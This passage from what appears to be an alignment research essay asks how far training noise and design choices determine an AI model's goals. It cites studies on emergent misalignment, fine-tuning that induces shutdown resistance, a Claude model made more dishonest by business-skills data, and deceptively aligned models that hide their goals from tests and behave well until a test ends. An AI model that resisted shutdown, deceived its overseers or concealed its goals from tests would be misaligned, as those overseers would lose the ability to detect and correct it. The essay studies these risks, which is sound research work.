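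Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs reduced misaligned answers from 39 to 23 per cent for medicine, from 51 to 12.5 per cent for finance and from 42 to 11 per cent for sports. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that different harmful data changed the same parts of the network, probably because all three models started from the same weights.

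This gets closer to a cause than a behavioural score does, because it identifies components that help produce the misaligned answers. But those components could serve a goal, a role the model is playing or a general style of reckless advice. Internal signs can also be unreliable. Earlier work had linked an abrupt change in the fine-tuned weights to the start of misalignment, but Rao and colleagues found that such changes did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

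The comparison between design choices and noise therefore measures their effects on traits, and each source's share of the variation could be quite different for goals. Two seeds could produce models with different goals but the same trait scores, in which case the seed variance of the scores would be zero. Two seeds could also produce models that have the same goal, or no goal, but differ in how often a particular prompt elicits a harmful answer.

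## What does the answer imply for steering a model's goals?

Steering a model's goals means choosing a training recipe that gives a single run a high probability of producing the goal the developer intended. This is possible only if that probability differs among the recipes within the developer's reach. At a given loss, for example, alignment barely responded to Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate schedules, so a developer who could change only the schedule could hardly have steered the model.

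Sensitivity isn't enough, though. Steering has three further conditions:

- The developer can predict which goal a choice will produce, or can test for it afterwards.
- The effect is large compared with seed variance.
- The effect survives any later training.

Most of the evidence on these conditions concerns traits, so it bears on goals only indirectly.

### Predicting what a choice will do

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for ordinary-looking fine-tuning data with unexpected effects (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). The program found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

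Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and picked a behaviour they expected each to cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86 per cent of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67 per cent of the datasets and so would have beaten the researchers' score if given every time. The program had searched for surprising data, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

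In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show more of one trait and measured the effect on 23 others. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to claim to be sentient often made it more power-seeking.

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting these side effects. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects of fine-tuning. Instructing the same model to act out the trait, without any training, gave 0.58, and fine-tuning other models on the same data gave 0.71. A trial run on another model therefore predicted the outcome much better than reasoning about the data did. The trial has to use the same training method, because the side effects of reinforcement learning had a correlation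 of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning. They ran each combination once, so seed variance may account for some of what the forecasts missed.

Other work looks for warning signs inside the model before training. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests a method for forecasting the biases a model will learn from data that human and automated screening had cleared of any visible link to those biases.

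### Effects smaller than the noise

Suppose a new recipe raises p from 20 to 60 per cent. If the developer trains one model with each recipe, the new recipe will succeed and the old one fail 48 per cent of the time. The two will have the same result 44 per cent of the time, and the old recipe will look better 8 per cent of the time. The developer needs somewhat more than 20 runs of each recipe for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

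The comparison also needs the right baseline. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on data with no bias towards any animal still changed their preferences for particular animals, in no consistent direction. The strongest initial preferences fluctuated most. A developer who compared a fine-tuned model only with the original could mistake this drift for an effect of the data. Ye and colleagues also found that when they repeated the fine-tuning, some of their datasets no longer produced the side effect.

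Even a well-established effect doesn't guarantee the result of a single run. If a design choice produces the intended goal with a probability of 60 per cent, two runs in five still fail on average, so the developer has to test the particular model they plan to release.

### Effects that later training removes

The clearest failure of the third condition is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The two possible motives are to follow a charter, whose rules for choosing a crew never mention cost, and to hire the cheapest crew. In a step known as midtraining, the researchers continued pretraining the models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same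 choice.

In tests where the two motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Midtraining had therefore determined how the models resolved an ambiguity in the later data, which is what a developer trying to steer a model's goals would want.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the cheapest crew was the right answer and the charter's choice was wrong. The first model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The reverse change reduced the profit-trained model's rate from 92 to 46 per cent. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 distinguished between them, which helps explain their influence. But a developer would find it hard to guarantee that a large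 dataset contains no examples that contradict the intended motive.

Ordinary questions didn't reveal the change, because the charter-trained models described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation with or without the 164 examples. To detect it, a developer would have had to test situations where following the charter cost money.

Most of these results come from one seed per condition, though the pattern held across three models. Baines and colleagues also review mixed evidence from AI companies. In an Anthropic study, the effects of similar documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but in an OpenAI study they tended to disappear during training on reasoning. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, later training weakened but did not remove the benefit of good examples. The developer therefore has to repeat the test after the last stage of training.

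### Four combinations of noise and choice

A developer's options depend on how sensitive the goal is to noise and to design choices. The percentages in this table are invented and show the share of runs that end with the intended goal.

| Sensitivity to noise | Sensitivity to choices | Recipe A | Recipe B | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 1% | 99% | Find B by testing, then repeat it |
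| High | High | 20% | 60% | Use B to improve the odds, then test every run |
| High | Low | 50% | 50% | Train several models and select one |
| Low | Low | 1% | 1% | Try much larger changes |

Steering is easiest when random noise has little effect and design choices have a large one, because a few test runs then show what a training recipe does. But mistakes are just as repeatable. The CoinRun agents ignored the coin whatever the seed, so trying more seeds would not have helped. Agents became less likely to run past the coin when Langosco and colleagues changed the recipe by placing it at random in some of the training levels, and the effect grew with the share of such levels.

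When noise and design choices both have large effects, the developer can change the probability of success but can't rely on any single run. With recipe B in the table, three runs have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one success, compared with 49 per cent for recipe A. The developer still needs a test to identify which runs succeeded.

In one version of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line differed only in their random seed, but roughly half preferred a green line and the other half a red one. If no available training recipe shifts such a split, the developer can only select among finished models.

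The result then depends on how good the test is. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, describes a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer's test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. If it also passed a second, independent test of the same accuracy, the chance that it is aligned would rise to 90 per cent. But the tests may not be independent, since a model that conceals its goal in one may well conceal it in the other.

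Selecting finished models is also safer than training them to pass the test. A developer who picks from ten models can end up with one that fools the test only if such a model happens to be among the ten, whereas training on the test pushes the model with every update towards passing it by whatever means. Hubinger similarly warned in his 2022 talk that retraining a model after catching it in deception would probably make it better at hiding.

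When random noise and small design choices both have little effect on a model's goal, nearby training recipes all produce much the same goal. If that goal is the intended one, the developer has nothing to fix. Otherwise, the developer needs different data, a different training objective or a different architecture. It is hard to know in advance how large the change must be. With emergent misalignment, adding a single instruction was enough.

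### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

In the exchange about the L1 penalty, one commenter imagined an outcome that almost no random start would produce, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. We can measure how much selection such an outcome requires in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities:

bits = log₂(1/p) = log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 50

A developer relying on luck would need about 10¹⁵ runs on average. If each run took one second, a million computers working in parallel would need about 32 years.

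Experiments with different seeds miss outcomes far more common than this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. If the true rate is one in 512, or 9 bits, an experiment with 100 seeds would miss such agents 82 per cent of the time.

A small change to the training recipe can make a nearly impossible outcome common. Suppose a behaviour appears only if one particular starting weight is greater than 8, and the recipe draws that weight from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of the behaviour is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the developer multiplies the scale of the initial weights by ten, the probability rises to 21 per cent, an increase equivalent to 48 bits of selection.

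The developer may not know which setting to change. If one of 1,000 plausible changes works reliably, trying them all takes 1,000 runs, or about 10 bits of search, which is still far fewer runs than relying on random variation would take. The developer also needs to recognize success. If random runs produce a good model with probability p = 10⁻¹⁵, a test that wrongly passed one bad model in a million would pass about a billion bad models for every good one.

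In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger expects training to favour deceptively aligned models by default. These models behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. He ends by asking how strongly training favours them over safe models, measured in bits. He suggests that something like ensembling might be enough to overcome a gap of 10 bits, but that a gap of 10,000 bits may require developers to change training fundamentally.

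These numbers can be read as odds. Ten bits would mean about one safe model for every 1,000 deceptive ones, and 10,000 bits would mean about one for every 10³⁰¹⁰, which no feasible number of reruns would find. Even 1,000 runs would be unaffordable for a very large model. A developer who can afford eight runs gets at most 3 bits of selection.

The test's ability to identify aligned models also limits selection. The test described above multiplies the odds of an aligned model by nine, which is 3.2 bits of evidence. Hubinger argues that deceptive and aligned models behave identically during training, so a test of training behaviour alone could not distinguish them. He therefore wants developers to change the inductive bias or look inside the model.

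The size of the gap depends on the training recipe, and changing the recipe could narrow or widen it by thousands of bits. Nobody has measured the gap for any recipe, and Hubinger presents his own view as a guess.

### Deliberate choices with unforeseen effects

Developers make many choices to save time or money without considering how those choices might affect a model's goals. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrate the risk. They move around a small grid world, collecting apples and picking up shields against monsters. Some trained in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 200.

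During the first 25 steps, monsters are nearly always present and shields are useful. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters. When tested for 200 steps, agents trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long ones. A developer might well choose shorter episodes because they take less compute, without intending the agents to keep collecting shields once the monsters are gone.

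Ye and colleagues cite the case of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on data meant to teach business skills. After releasing the model, Anthropic found that the data had made it more dishonest.

For the purposes of steering, then, the variance of a trait has three parts:

total variance = foreseen effects of choices + unforeseen effects of choices + training noise

Squaring a forecast's correlation with the outcome gives roughly the share of the variation that the forecast accounts for. Based on figures from Hunter and colleagues, that share is about 12 per cent for Claude's forecasts and 50 per cent for trial runs on other models. If design choices caused half of all variation in a trait, a developer would foresee about 6 per cent of the total using Claude's forecasts, or 25 per cent using trial runs. The rest of the variation due to design choices acts like noise with respect to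 goals, because the developer makes each choice for one purpose and gets its other effects by chance.

Unlike seed variance, these effects recur whenever someone repeats the recipe. Running more seeds won't average them out, and every model trained on the same data may share them. But they are also easier to trace and correct because they recur. Ye and colleagues report that the discovery about the business data led to better training for Claude Opus 4.8.

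### What the 2022 posts recommend

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger list several practical consequences of high path dependence. Their broad definition includes variation from both random noise and deliberate design choices, so we should ask which of the two each consequence depends on.

They expect checks during training to be more reliable when path dependence is high, because a property found halfway through will probably persist. Comparing seeds or recipes does not measure whether properties persist within a run. If noise did not change how runs of a recipe ended, the developer could examine one finished model and skip the checks on later runs. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the best moment to stop varied with the seed, so checking each run was useful.

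Another reason to look early, according to Hubinger, is that a model that hasn't yet become deceptive has no motive to hide from researchers inspecting it, so they can find a bad proxy goal and try to correct it. However, the check has to measure something that predicts behaviour, and the internal changes that Rao and colleagues tracked did not do so reliably.

The hope that a good property, such as answering honestly, will survive as a model becomes more capable also depends on circuits persisting through training. If new circuits replace the old ones late in training, an honest model may not stay honest, even if the runs are very similar to one another.

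Intervening early in training can steer a model's goals only if those goals are sensitive to the developer's choices. Differences between seeds show that more than one outcome is possible, but not that a developer can bring about a particular one. Even if interventions do change a model's goals, early ones don't necessarily work best. When Tice and colleagues measured their models straight after pretraining, adding the documents about AI late had changed misaligned behaviour more than including them throughout.

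Consistency between laboratories depends on both random noise and design choices. Hebbar and Hubinger argue that if path dependence is high, laboratories might have to copy one another's training procedures very exactly. Copying would reduce the variation caused by different recipes, but not the variation caused by noise. If a recipe produces a safe model 90 per cent of the time and five laboratories each run it once, the chance that all five models are safe is 59 per cent, so each laboratory would still have to test its own model.

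One suggestion is that mistakes in copying might be easy to notice if they also damaged a model's capabilities. McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment is discouraging, because the differences between runs didn't show up in the standard scores.

Hebbar and Hubinger also expect high path dependence to make it harder to design training around a simple rule, such as always favouring the smallest circuit that does the task. Sensitivity to design choices need not prevent this, since each optimizer might follow its own simple rule, as gradient descent did in the two-weight example. Noise is a more serious problem, because if the seed decides between several solutions, no such rule can determine which one training produces.

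Finally, they say that path dependence affects how likely a model is to acquire the wrong goal. In his talk, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment was the likely default whether path dependence was high or low. His argument implies that the degree of path dependence matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to worry.

### Objections

Developers largely can't steer a model's goals if they can't measure them. At present, they can steer traits and observe what a model does when two motives conflict. Baines and colleagues also varied how much a model had to give up to follow the charter. As that amount rose, the model that had seen only ambiguous examples kept following the charter, while the one that had seen the 164 conflicting examples followed it less and less. Such tests are better evidence of what a model is pursuing than its own description of its values.

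These tests still measure only behaviour, though, and a model that recognizes a test can behave well until it ends. Hubinger expects that staged opportunities to misbehave would expose some early deceptive models but stop working as models became better at recognizing the tests. Developers would then have no reliable test for the goals they most need to detect.

Results from small models may also not apply to large ones. Ye and colleagues chose their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, then fine-tuned five others with up to 14 billion. The side effect was the same in all five models for 72 per cent of the datasets, but for only 53 per cent of those whose effects were hardest to predict. Small-scale trials may therefore be least reliable when effects are hard to predict, which is when developers most need them.

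Tests on small models can also make a method look ineffective when it works on larger ones. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, midtraining had no effect at any dose on the smallest model, which had 4 billion weights, but it strongly affected the larger ones. Testing models of several sizes would show whether an effect grows or shrinks with scale. None of these studies can show whether the trend continues to frontier models.

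The third objection is that the sensitivity that lets developers steer a model also allows accidents. A developer has to find a change that produces the intended goal, whereas an accident can happen without anyone looking for it. The 164 conflicting examples could easily have been labelling errors. The thousands of datasets that Ye and colleagues found suggest that harmful side effects have many possible sources, but because the search was deliberate, they are weak evidence of how often such effects arise in ordinary data.

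This is a good reason to repeat the tests after every change to the training recipe, including changes meant only to save money. It also suggests that developers should want a model's goals to respond strongly to the training that sets them and weakly to everything that follows. The midtraining experiments show how far current methods are from that ideal, since the later stage had the stronger influence.
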